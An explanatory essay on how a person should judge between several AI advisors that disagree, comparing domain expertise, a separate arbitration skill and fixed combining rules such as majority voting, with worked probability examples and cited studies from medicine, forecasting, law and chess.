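# Does overseeing several disagreeing AI advisors take domain expertise or a separate arbitration skill?

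## What the person in charge has to decide when AI advisors disagree

People who use AI to help with a decision can often consult several systems. A doctor can show the same scan to chatbots from rival companies, and a storm forecaster works from a set of computer models. When the answers conflict, someone has to decide what to do. It is an open question whether doing this well takes knowledge of the subject or a separate skill of judging between sources of advice. Most people may also do it badly, and a fixed procedure such as a majority vote may do it better.

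A case in *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), a benchmark of real patient cases, shows the difficulty of choosing between AI advisors that disagree. Seven AI systems received X-ray and CT images of a 33-year-old man who had injured his pelvis in a road accident five days earlier. They had to choose whether surgeons should fix the injury from the front, the back or both sides. Five systems (DeepSeek Vision, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2) recommended both sides. Claude Fable 5 recommended the back only. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol gave the correct answer, the front only.

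A surgeon who had asked all seven systems would have had little basis for choosing between their answers. Counting votes would have led to the wrong operation. Past performance would not have helped either, because ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed only five of the benchmark's 32 cases, the joint lowest score, and failed this same patient's case when the researchers asked for a written answer instead of a choice between options. Tone was no guide, since no system expressed doubt on any case it failed. The one clue was that DeepSeek Vision's explanation wrongly stated that the CT scan had not been uploaded. Someone with no knowledge of orthopaedics could spot that error and would have good reason to ignore DeepSeek's vote, but four systems would still favour the wrong operation. It takes a surgeon's training to see from the scan that the front approach is enough.

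Sharma and colleagues chose difficult cases, so the failure rates don't describe everyday use. The surgeon's predicament is more general, and three terms help describe it. An *advisor* is an AI system that gives an answer or recommendation but does not make the final decision (in older studies, it may be a person or a chess engine). The *arbiter* is the person who decides what to do when advisors disagree. A *split* is a case on which the advisors do not all give the same answer.

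### What an arbiter can do about a split

The arbiter can choose one of the answers, combine them, investigate further, or decline to decide. The sensible choice depends largely on the kind of question.

When advisors' answers are numbers or places on a map, a point in between can be a sensible choice. In October 2026 the US National Hurricane Center had to issue a single forecast for Hurricane Isaias while its models disagreed about where the storm would land. The traditional models, which solve the equations of atmospheric physics, favoured Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models leaned toward Alabama or the Florida panhandle (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). On 7 October the center moved its predicted track east, but still kept it west of the average forecast from Google DeepMind's AI model (EconoTimes, 2026, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast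 East as AI Models Point Farther East*). The storm made landfall near Destin, Florida, and DeepMind's model had come closest. The center's director told Meszaros (2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*) that its blended forecast beat DeepMind's on the storm's strength.

Compromise works less well in surgery. If one advisor recommends "front" and another "back", doing both is the excessive operation that five of the seven systems recommended. For questions like this, combining the answers usually means taking a vote. A vote and an average are both *combining rules*, procedures fixed in advance that turn several answers into one.

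Investigating further might mean ordering another test, rereading the scan or asking someone else. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) studied the effect of a second opinion on people judging whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI model's help. When a second opinion always appeared next to the AI's answer, people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy did not significantly change. In a later experiment with 336 people, some participants could request another person's opinion. Those who did so at least once accepted fewer AI mistakes without rejecting more correct answers, but only where the second opinion tended to agree with the AI. These people had selected themselves by asking, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the common-sense idea that more advice is most useful when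 a particular doubt prompts the request.

Declining to decide usually means passing the case to someone better placed to judge it. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) proposes sending a case to an expert when two diagnostic models disagree. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends that when medical AI agents make incompatible claims about the same finding, the system should show the conflict to a clinician instead of smoothing it over. Someone still has to make the final decision. Hurricane forecasters, who update the public every six hours during a storm, can't pass it to anyone else.

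### Separating expertise from arbitration skill

*Domain expertise* here means the ability to solve the kind of problem at issue without the advisors. Its measure is *solo accuracy*, how often a person is right without advice. *Arbitration skill* is whatever makes a person better at settling disagreements between advisors than their solo accuracy predicts. Detecting it also requires measuring *split accuracy*, how often the person's final answer is right when the advisors disagree.

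Suppose two radiologists each decide correctly in 90% of the cases where their AI advisors disagree. Reading those same scans alone, one is right 90% of the time and the other 65%. The stronger reader may simply be reading the scan and siding with whichever advisor agrees. The weaker reader must be getting the extra accuracy from something else, perhaps from noticing gaps in an advisor's reasoning or knowing which system tends to miss which kind of fracture. A hospital that recorded only final decisions could not tell the two radiologists apart, so it would not know which ability to look for in its next hire. If it recorded only unaided readings, it would pass over the weaker reader, who settles disagreements just as well.

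Both measures should come from the same cases, because the cases on which advisors split are often harder than average. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, the cases on which the two models disagreed often involved subtle findings, such as a mildly enlarged heart. If an expert is right 90% of the time in general and 75% of the time on splits, the drop may come entirely from harder scans rather than from trouble with arbitration.

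Psychologists developed an experimental design called the judge-advisor system to study how people take advice from one another, and it yields both numbers. The "judge" is the arbiter. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) follows the usual order. Participants answer a question and state their confidence, receive advice, then give a final answer with the first one still visible on the screen. In some versions, they then learn whether their final answer was right. The first answers give solo accuracy. With more than one advisor, the final answers on cases where the advisors disagree give split accuracy.

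In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used this design with panels of one, three or five AI advisors. Each participant judged 50 profiles, predicting, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. Every advisor was right on exactly 70% of cases, and participants' first answers were right on about 64%. When a panel of three split, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones in all three tasks. When a panel of five split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly.

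In the income task, disagreement among the three advisors made participants less ready to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. When participants were wrong, they switched to the correct answer 90% of the time if the whole panel gave it, but only 46% of the time if just a majority did. When participants were right, they kept their answer 60% of the time against a wrong majority, but only 21% of the time against a panel that was unanimously wrong. This general reluctance differs from *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, which an arbiter needs.

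Improving on one's own first answer is also a low standard. The participants could have followed the majority whenever the advisors disagreed, without thinking, and an arbiter who does worse than that reduces accuracy.

### The bar an arbiter has to clear

Suppose three advisors answer questions that each have two possible answers, and each advisor is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one advisor's mistake makes the others no more likely to be wrong. On any question, all three advisors may be right, or two, or one, or none.

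| Outcome | Calculation | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 51.2% |
| Two right, one wrong | 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 38.4% |
| One right, two wrong | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 9.6% |
| All three wrong | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.8% |

The 3 appears because any of the three advisors can be the one who disagrees. A majority vote is right in the top two rows, or 89.6% of cases. The advisors split in the middle two rows, which make up 48% of cases, and the majority is right in 80% of those splits (38.4% of all cases). At least one advisor is right in 99.2% of cases.

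An arbiter can safely accept a unanimous answer here, since it is right about 98.5% of the time. Everything then depends on the splits:

total accuracy = 51.2% + (48% × split accuracy)

An arbiter who is right in 80% of the cases where the advisors disagree brings overall accuracy to 89.6%, the same as a majority vote. The arbiter improves on the vote only when right in more than 80% of those cases. At 90%, overall accuracy rises to 94.4%, which roughly halves the number of errors. At 70%, it falls to 84.8%, and the organisation would have done better to use the majority vote. A perfect arbiter would reach 99.2%, because the arbiter can only choose among the advisors' answers and all three are sometimes wrong.

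The gap between 89.6% and 99.2% makes arbitration look attractive, because at least one advisor nearly always gives the right answer. But when advisors disagree, the majority is right four times out of five, so the arbiter has to identify the cases where it is wrong without overruling it in too many cases where it is right.

### When to overrule a majority

The bar is 80%, the accuracy of a single advisor, because opposing votes from equally accurate, independent advisors cancel. Suppose answers A and B start out equally likely. An advisor who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to recommend A when A is correct as when B is correct, so a vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by four, and a vote for B divides them by four. Two votes for A and one for B therefore leave odds of 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or four to one, which is the same 80% probability that A would have after a single vote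 for it.

Now add an arbiter who has worked out an answer independently and has nothing else to go on. This person is in effect a fourth voter. If each advisor has accuracy *p* and the arbiter has accuracy *q*, then when the arbiter favours B the odds on A become

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

and these odds fall below even only when *q* is greater than *p*. So the arbiter should overrule the majority only if more accurate than a single advisor. Being less accurate than the majority vote as a whole is no obstacle.

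The majority is right in 80 of 100 splits. An arbiter who is 90% accurate alone and always follows their own answer will wrongly overrule the majority in 8 of those 80 and rightly overrule it in 18 of the other 20, for a total of 90 correct answers. With 70% solo accuracy, the same policy wrongly overrules the majority 24 times and rightly overrules it 14 times, for a total of 70. The less accurate arbiter should follow the majority even when they disagree with it, though that is hard to ask of a professional.

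An arbiter can improve on the advisors more easily when there are two of them than when there are three. If two equally accurate advisors disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so any accuracy above chance helps. With two independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time, settling splits by coin toss gives 80% accuracy overall, and an arbiter who gets 60% of the splits right raises that to 83.2%. With three such advisors, an arbiter who gets 60% of the splits right reaches only 80% overall, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote.

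Under the rule about overruling, people who are less accurate than the advisors on average can still help if they know when to trust themselves. Suppose an arbiter with 70% solo accuracy is right 90% of the time on half the cases and 50% of the time on the other half, while the advisors do equally well on both. If the arbiter can tell the halves apart, following their own answer on the first half and the majority on the second gives a split accuracy of 85% and a total of 92%. This requires good *calibration*, meaning that the arbiter's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Evidence about the advisors, such as DeepSeek's claim about the missing scan, can also raise split accuracy. Using either would count as arbitration skill, because solo accuracy alone would not have predicted the improvement.

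All of these figures depend on the advisors' judgments being independent. Jaquiery and Yeung point out that agreement is a sign of accuracy only when people reach their judgments separately and without a common bias. The systems that Sharma and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same cases. When advisors have such *shared errors*, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

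People disagree about what, if anything, enables a person to do better than a simple vote or average of the advisors' answers. Some favor domain expertise, arguing that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one, so the best arbiter is whoever would most often be right alone. Others think that weighing advisors is a separate skill, and that a middling practitioner who has it can outperform an expert who doesn't. Advocates of a fixed combining rule doubt that either kind of person can reliably beat the vote or average, and would let that result stand. Their view has roots in Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem that a majority of independent, better-than-chance voters becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows.

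## The case for domain expertise

The argument for domain expertise begins with a problem the philosopher Goldman (2001) posed in *Experts*: how should a layperson choose between two experts who contradict each other? Goldman's novice either has no opinion on the disputed question or doesn't trust their own opinion enough to use it, and can't learn the subject before having to decide. Another expert could compare each rival's claims with what they already know, but the novice has to judge the rivals without that knowledge.

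Whether this is possible depends on what the rivals say. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the field and the novice can't tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can. In the injured pelvis case, "fixing the front will be enough" is esoteric to anyone without surgical training. DeepSeek Vision's claim that nobody had uploaded the CT scan was exoteric, since anyone could look at the files. Much of an expert's argument is usually esoteric, and even a novice who understands every sentence may not know how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

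### What a novice can go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He wrote the list about people, but it also makes sense for AI systems. Goldman (2018) later defined expertise by what experts can do for laypeople, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018) notes that he counted algorithms such as Google's search engine as experts.

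A novice who can't assess the experts' arguments may still learn something from how they debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can also give. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks even rebuttals are a poor guide, because a well-prepared debater will outperform a genuine expert who isn't good at debating.

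AI advisors make this harder. A chatbot can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, so the advisor with the last word may just be the one the user asked last. Many systems also display steps of reasoning, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that these steps don't always reflect how the system reached its answer. It also cites evidence that an explanation can make people trust an AI even when the explanation's content is random. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that some wrong answers about scholarly papers included tangential background that hid the mistake. Experiments are needed to find out whether a structured debate between AI systems would help a judge.

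Agreement from other experts is worth something only if they might have noticed a mistake. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. When a second expert agrees with the first, the odds that the first is right should be multiplied by

P(second agrees, if the first is right) ÷ P(second agrees, if the first is wrong)

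On a question with two possible answers, agreement from an independent second expert who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds that the first expert is right by 4, as it did for the independent advisors earlier. A follower's agreement leaves the odds unchanged, because a follower agrees whether the first expert is right or wrong. Someone who copies the first expert half the time, and otherwise judges independently with 80% accuracy, will agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, so their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

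A novice who counts the experts on each side can't tell these cases apart. Levy adds that scientists routinely and legitimately rely on one another, and that judging when they do so too much takes detailed knowledge of the field. Cheng's *The Consensus Rule* proposes that courts ask whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, instead of asking laypeople whether the drug causes the disease. That question is easier, but someone still has to decide who belongs to the community and how independent its members are.

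Independence is just as hard to judge in AI advisors, which have often learned from much the same text. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), language models shifted toward endorsed answers, especially when the endorser seemed more expert. They did this even when the endorsed answer was wrong, and became more confident in the error. Two advisors that have read the same mistaken guideline might therefore agree only because they both read it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that drew on several types of input, and some also saw the AI's output for each type separately. They followed the advice more often when they saw that these outputs agreed. Seeing the outputs disagree didn't change their decisions, although disagreement appeared to be a useful warning that the AI was wrong.

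Goldman treats third-party appraisals, such as ratings and credentials, as another form of agreement, since institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the institutions accept. A novice can easily look up a degree, but Levy points out that both sides in long-running disputes tend to have excellent credentials. AI systems have no degrees, and the nearest equivalents are a regulator's approval, which two rival systems may both have, and benchmark scores, which are track records.

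An expert's interests are often easier to discover than anything else about them. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Knowing experts' interests helps when one has a stake in the answer and the other doesn't. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody knows which of them are. An arbiter of AI advisors is often in that position. Rival chatbots come from companies that all want customers, but none of those companies gains if a surgeon operates from the front instead of the back. A conflict of interest would be more informative if one system recommended its own maker's product.

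That leaves track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can use them because some claims that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who sees an astronomer repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that the astronomer has expertise without acquiring any.

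Track records are even more useful with AI systems than with people. A juror can't investigate an expert witness's past, but a hospital can test every system it is considering on the same thousand old scans. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes demonstrable competence among the things trust in AI should rest on. But often only someone who knows the subject can tell which past answers were right. A good record also can't be used to identify the exceptions, such as the pelvis case. And if the arbiter always follows the system with the better record, the hospital could make that a rule and do without the arbiter.

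### The argument, and Brewer's version of it

Goldman ended with a mixed verdict, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Levy is more pessimistic and argues that using any of the five kinds of evidence well takes the very expertise that the novice lacks. The case for domain expertise rests on this pessimistic view and has three steps:

1. When advisors disagree, the reasons that separate the right answer from the wrong one lie inside the subject.
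2. An advisor who is wrong can be just as fluent and confident as one who is right.
3. Therefore only someone who can follow the reasons can choose reliably.

The legal scholar Scott Brewer made a similar argument about trials, where judges and jurors without scientific training must decide between opposing expert witnesses. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) illustrates the problem with a case adapted from one that reached the US Supreme Court. An electrician who smokes heavily has lung cancer and blames PCBs, industrial chemicals he was exposed to at work. Two eminent toxicologists find this plausible, citing studies of mice and a reinterpretation of data on people. Dillon then asks what a layperson should do if two equally qualified doctors read the same studies and conclude the opposite. The layperson can't simply defer to experts on whether the mouse results apply to people, because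 the experts disagree.

Brewer considered four ways for a layperson to choose between expert witnesses. Laypeople can second-guess the science, which they aren't equipped to do. They can look for lapses in general logic, such as self-contradiction, but few lapses are obvious enough for them to catch. They can go by the witnesses' demeanour, which has no particular connection with being right, or by credentials, which are often evenly matched. Brewer concluded that when sincere experts have roughly equal credentials, a layperson will on average do no better than a coin toss. He proposed giving the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific competence.

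Judges weigh conflicting testimony for a living, so if arbitration were a general skill, they ought to have it. Dillon describes a survey of 400 US state judges in which 88% said that falsifiability, meaning whether a test could show a claim to be wrong, was a useful guide to the reliability of scientific evidence, but only 6% showed that they clearly understood the idea. In an experiment, the soundness of the underlying study did not significantly influence judges' decisions about whether to admit a psychologist's testimony. Few researchers have studied how judges decide between conflicting experts, but those who have mostly found that judges perform much as jurors do. This evidence counts against a general skill, though not decisively, because judges seldom find out which expert was right and so may have learned little from years of practice.

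### How well the argument holds up

A careful outsider can sometimes find the decisive reason to reject an answer, such as a missing file, an arithmetic error or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. But such an error may not settle the disagreement, as with DeepSeek's mistake in the pelvis case.

A wrong answer can also look as good as a right one. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes several studies in which ChatGPT's answers, accurate or flawed, were often indistinguishable from a person's. But an imperfect sign of accuracy can still be useful. If an advisor is right 70% of the time when it sounds confident and 50% when it sounds hesitant, its tone is worth noticing even though 30% of its confident answers are wrong.

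Levy replies that when such signs are enough to settle a dispute, people have usually settled it already, so the signs don't help with the disputes that persist. This is persuasive about public controversies such as climate change, in which some participants work hard to keep the dispute alive. It is less persuasive about AI advisors, because each case can bring new disagreements and nobody has already settled the easy ones. Some will be hard problems, but others will exist only because one system misread a file, so a novice who catches the misreadings could do better than chance overall. Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin* reaches a compatible conclusion about courts, which is that no single criterion resolves every conflict between expert witnesses, because what makes testimony reliable varies from one kind to another.

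The conclusion that an arbiter must be able to follow the reasons also doesn't settle how much expertise this takes. Levy concedes in a footnote that judging between answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, partly because the arbiter can build on what the rivals agree on. Sometimes judging takes almost no expertise. Goldman points out that people who have no idea how to repair an air-conditioning system can still see whether a repair has worked. If one AI advisor blames the thermostat and another blames the fan motor, the owner can replace the cheaper part and see whether the system works.

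Checking can also be as hard as solving. Levy's example is a mechanic who recommends new brake pads. If the owner has them fitted and the car stops perfectly, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, in the pelvis case, if surgeons fix both the front and back and the patient recovers, that doesn't show that fixing the front alone would have failed. Trying an answer out helps the arbiter only when the rival answers predict different results.

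Often the arbiter can't test the advisors' answers and has to find the flaw in an advisor's reasoning. This takes knowledge of the subject, but perhaps less than solving the problem would. A radiologist might overlook a hairline fracture but recognise it once an advisor points to it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to speak a field's language without being able to do its work. People with this ability might also recognise a flaw once an advisor points it out.

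Even experts miss many mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to review them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Given a randomly chosen planted error and a randomly chosen correct output, they would agree less with the error 77% of the time. This roughly indicates how well they might choose between two conflicting advisors, though rating outputs is a different task from choosing between them. The experts also often recognised a problem without changing their own rating, so an expert arbiter may see that an advisor is wrong and still not act on it.

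### What the position predicts

If the person who best understands the subject is also the best arbiter, people who are more accurate on their own should also be more accurate when their AI advisors disagree. Suppose a hospital ranked its doctors by how well they read scans alone, and then by how well they settled disagreements between AI advisors about the same scans. The two rankings should be similar. Hospitals that ask a senior radiologist to decide when two colleagues disagree already make a similar assumption.

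However, a weak match between the rankings wouldn't refute the position, because checking can be easier than solving. A doctor who is poor at finding fractures but good at recognising them once an advisor points them out would do better when advisors disagree than their solo accuracy predicts. That would look like arbitration skill, even if it came entirely from knowing what fractures look like.

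A better test is to move the arbiter to a different subject. Levy draws on the idea of *epistemic trespassing*, in which experts pass judgment on questions outside their own field. Someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically be unable to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Suppose a radiologist is right about 65% of scans when working alone, and about 90% of the scans on which AI advisors disagree. If knowledge of the subject makes someone a good arbiter, the radiologist should lose that advantage when the advisors disagree about a tax return. If the advantage remained, knowledge of radiology couldn't explain it.

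## The case for a separate arbitration skill

The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov argued in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, that knowing the most about chess doesn't make someone the best at using chess computers. In 1998 he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess. A month later they played again, each with a PC running chess software, and drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the software had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The essay's main example is a 2005 online tournament in which two amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their machines, and concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

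If the best arbiter were whoever understood the subject best, the grandmasters should have won. But "process" could include things like how many computers a team runs and how it spends its time. Amateurs who enter chess tournaments also know a good deal about chess. And if anyone could have followed the amateurs' process from written instructions, it would be a fixed procedure rather than a personal skill. The result would support a separate arbitration skill only if the amateurs made better judgments than other people would have made with the same computers and instructions.

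### Judging experts without being one

The sociologists Collins and Evans have tried to classify the abilities an overseer might have. They distinguish *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk a field's language, from *contributory expertise*, the ability to do its work. They call abilities to judge experts *meta-expertises*.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) gives an example of interactional expertise from Collins's years among physicists at LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 LIGO's director, Barry Barish, was confident that its four-kilometre detectors would work. A disaffected LIGO scientist thought the team first needed to do more research into noise (disturbances that could hide the signal). Barish argued that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary noise level, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity.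 Collins, who is not a physicist, asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", which the larger detectors would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that power recycling could introduce new noise, though only of a kind that the team could deal with through hard work.

Collins found a gap in an expert's argument without being able to build a detector. But this took long immersion in one field, and it would not help him in an unrelated one such as tax. A reviewer in Physics World doubted that interactional expertise is enough even within the field, arguing that a physicist from another specialty would be a better referee for a technical paper. Interactional expertise therefore looks more like a kind of subject knowledge that solo accuracy doesn't measure than a separate arbitration skill.

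The meta-expertises are more promising. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) distinguishes those that require some understanding of the subject from those that don't.

| Meta-expertise | What the judgment rests on | Knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous discrimination | Everyday impressions, such as an expert's demeanour | None |
| Local discrimination | Familiarity with how particular experts or institutions behave | None |
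| Referred discrimination | Experience of dealing with experts in another field | None |
| Downward discrimination | Knowing enough to recognise people who know less | Some |
| Technical connoisseurship | Familiarity with using what the experts produce | Some |

Collins and colleagues consider everyday impressions too unreliable to count. Judgments based on local knowledge can be better. For example, people living near the Sellafield nuclear site in England distrusted official reassurances because they knew the institution had not been fully open before.

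Referred discrimination comes closest to arbitration skill. A manager who has worked with scientists in one field knows that advocates of an approach often insist that it is simple and that its rivals will never work. The manager can allow for this in a new field without understanding the science. Similarly, someone who has caught chatbots inventing legal references might know to check the references when two chatbots disagree about medicine.

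### The parts of the skill

To argue that arbitration is a separate skill, we first need to say what a skilled arbiter does. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists what a team of human and AI scientists needs to work out, including who has shown competence at which task, when to collect judgments independently, how to investigate disagreements, and when an experiment should settle them. An arbiter's version of this list might have five parts: knowing where each advisor tends to fail, noticing when advisors aren't independent, devising a check that distinguishes between the rival answers, knowing how far to trust one's own judgment, and deciding when to stop investigating.

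An example adapted from *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) shows how these might work together. A school administrator who can't program wants the first names of all students who own both a cat and a dog. Three AI advisors, A, B and C, each write a database query. A's and B's queries return the same list, and C's returns a shorter one.

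Query C is right. The other two queries list the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then keep the names that appear in both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, "Alice" ends up in the result even though neither student owns both. Even expert programmers find this mistake hard to see in the code.

Suppose that one of the two lists must be right, and that the administrator starts with no reason to prefer either. The table uses the same odds calculation as before to show how the probability assigned to the longer list, which is in fact wrong, changes as the administrator takes more into account.

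| What the administrator takes into account | Odds on the longer list | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two votes to one, with each advisor usually right 80% of the time | 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 | 80% |
| A and B are right only 60% of the time on requests containing "both" | 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.56 | 36% |
| A and B are effectively the same advisor | 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 | 27% |
| A check favours C, and the administrator reads such checks correctly 90% of the time | 0.375 ÷ 9 = 0.04 | 4% |

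The second row depends on a *failure map*, meaning knowledge of which advisor tends to go wrong on which kind of case. The administrator could have built one by keeping a record of past requests, without knowing why "both" causes trouble. Researchers could test this ability by asking people to predict which advisor will be wrong before showing them any answers.

The third row requires noticing that the advisors aren't independent. The administrator might see that A's and B's queries contain the same misspelled label, which two programmers working separately would be unlikely to produce. Perhaps both products run on the same model. Researchers could test for this skill by adding a duplicate advisor to a panel and checking whether people give it less weight. People may not do so naturally, since Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which people with several advisors were under pressure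 to follow the majority even when it was wrong.

For the check in the last row, the administrator invents a school with only two students, Alice Jones with her dog and Alice Smith with her cat, and runs the queries on it. A and B's query returns "Alice", while C's returns no one. Anyone can see that C's result is right, because neither student owns both animals. Inventing a student who owned both would not have helped, because both queries would have returned that student's name. Researchers could ask people to propose checks and count how often a check would give different results for the rival answers.

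Zhong and colleagues built software that searches for small databases on which rival queries give different outputs, then asks people which output is right. Eleven people who couldn't program used it on 240 requests. The queries selected through their answers were right 75% of the time, the same as the database experts who had originally labelled the requests, and better than the AI model's own first choices, which were right 59% of the time. So people can choose well between queries that they couldn't have written or even read. However, the software devised the checks, and without it someone has to think of a database that makes the rival queries give different outputs.

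The administrator needs good calibration to judge how far a check should change their mind. If they read such results correctly only 60% of the time, perhaps because the test database is large and messy, the longer list still has a 20% chance of being right. An administrator who wrongly believed they read them correctly 90% of the time would be too confident in the result. Comparing people's stated confidence with their accuracy would test their calibration.

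Finally, the arbiter has to decide when to stop checking. The software stopped asking a person about a request when one query's probability rose above 90%, when it had asked three questions, or when it couldn't find another useful test. By that standard, the administrator could stop after the two-student check but would need to continue after the messy one. A wrong operation would justify more checking than a wrong list of pet owners. Researchers could test people's judgment about when to stop by charging them for each check and seeing whether they earn more than a fixed stopping rule would.

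### Is it domain expertise under another name?

To use the knowledge that an AI system misses hairline fractures, a person has to know what a hairline fracture is and suspect that the scan at hand might contain one, which takes training in radiology. If failure maps consist of such knowledge, the supposedly separate skill may just be domain expertise.

There is some evidence for this objection. In *SciPredict* (2026), AI models tried to predict the results of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as more feasible to predict, but the models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The experts' knowledge of the science presumably helped them see which predictions to trust. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), which tested online workers with little expertise in their tasks, acknowledges that doctors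 or lawyers might notice AI failures more often.

The best reply is that people can learn where an advisor fails from its track record, even when they can't solve the cases themselves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, isolated this ability in a game. Players watched objects on a virtual assembly line while an AI called Marvin advised them whether each was defective. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't draw on expertise. They could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that found the correct answer but earned nothing. They then saw the result.

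In one version, Marvin failed only on small circles. One player learned to reject small red circles, then small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. When all of Marvin's errors fell within one group like this, the share of players making the best choice rose over time and reached 100%. The researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which probably makes the learning look more reliable than it was. Still, the remaining players learned when to distrust an advisor on a task they could not solve themselves.

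They learned very little when some of Marvin's errors fell outside the main group. Real advisors' errors may often be like that. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people worked with an AI to judge whether blood vessels in videos were flowing or stalled. Afterwards, 72% said they didn't know or were unsure what types of errors the AI made. Most thought it made as many errors on flowing vessels as on stalled ones, whether or not they had used a version tuned to favour one kind.

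Teaching people where a model is reliable can help them judge when to rely on it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people when they would rely on an older model, GPT-3.5, for multiple-choice questions in various subjects. After a lesson on the model's strengths and weaknesses, 18 of them got better at anticipating its failures. The study had no comparison group, and people saw the same questions before and after the lesson, so practice may explain part of the gain. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied warnings that didn't fit. Even people who have learned a model's strengths and weaknesses may need knowledge of the subject to tell which ones apply to a given case.

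An earlier experiment with the same lesson material found no improvement in people's final answers. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may rightly reject an AI's answer and still not know the correct one. This is less of a problem for an arbiter with two advisors, because if the question has only two possible answers, rejecting one advisor's answer leaves the other's.

So the objection is strongest when only a trained person can recognise the cases where an advisor fails, as with hairline fractures, and much weaker when the warning sign is a patient's age, an older scanner or the word "both". Failure maps also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that replacing an AI with a more accurate version can make people's decisions worse if the new version makes mistakes where they had learned to trust the old one. If any part of this skill is general, it is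 probably the ability to draw new maps, since a map of one system's mistakes helps little with another.

### How to tell whether the skill exists

If arbitration is a separate skill, people with equal solo accuracy should differ in split accuracy by more than luck would produce. Luck can produce quite large differences. For someone who is right on 80% of splits in the long run, the standard deviation of their score over 50 splits is

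√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

so one person scoring 76% and another 86% would not be strong evidence of a difference in skill. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites Riedl and Weidmann's finding that the ability to solve problems alone and the ability to solve them with AI are statistically distinct, though working with an AI isn't the same as choosing between several.

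The differences should also be stable, so that people who settle disagreements well this month do so next month. Even stable differences could come from hidden domain knowledge, which would be just as stable.

Arbitration skill should carry over to other subjects. A radiologist might not show it on the first day of working with tax returns, though, because knowing where radiology systems fail doesn't help predict where tax software will. A fair experiment would let everyone see the new advisors' track records, then measure who learned most from them.

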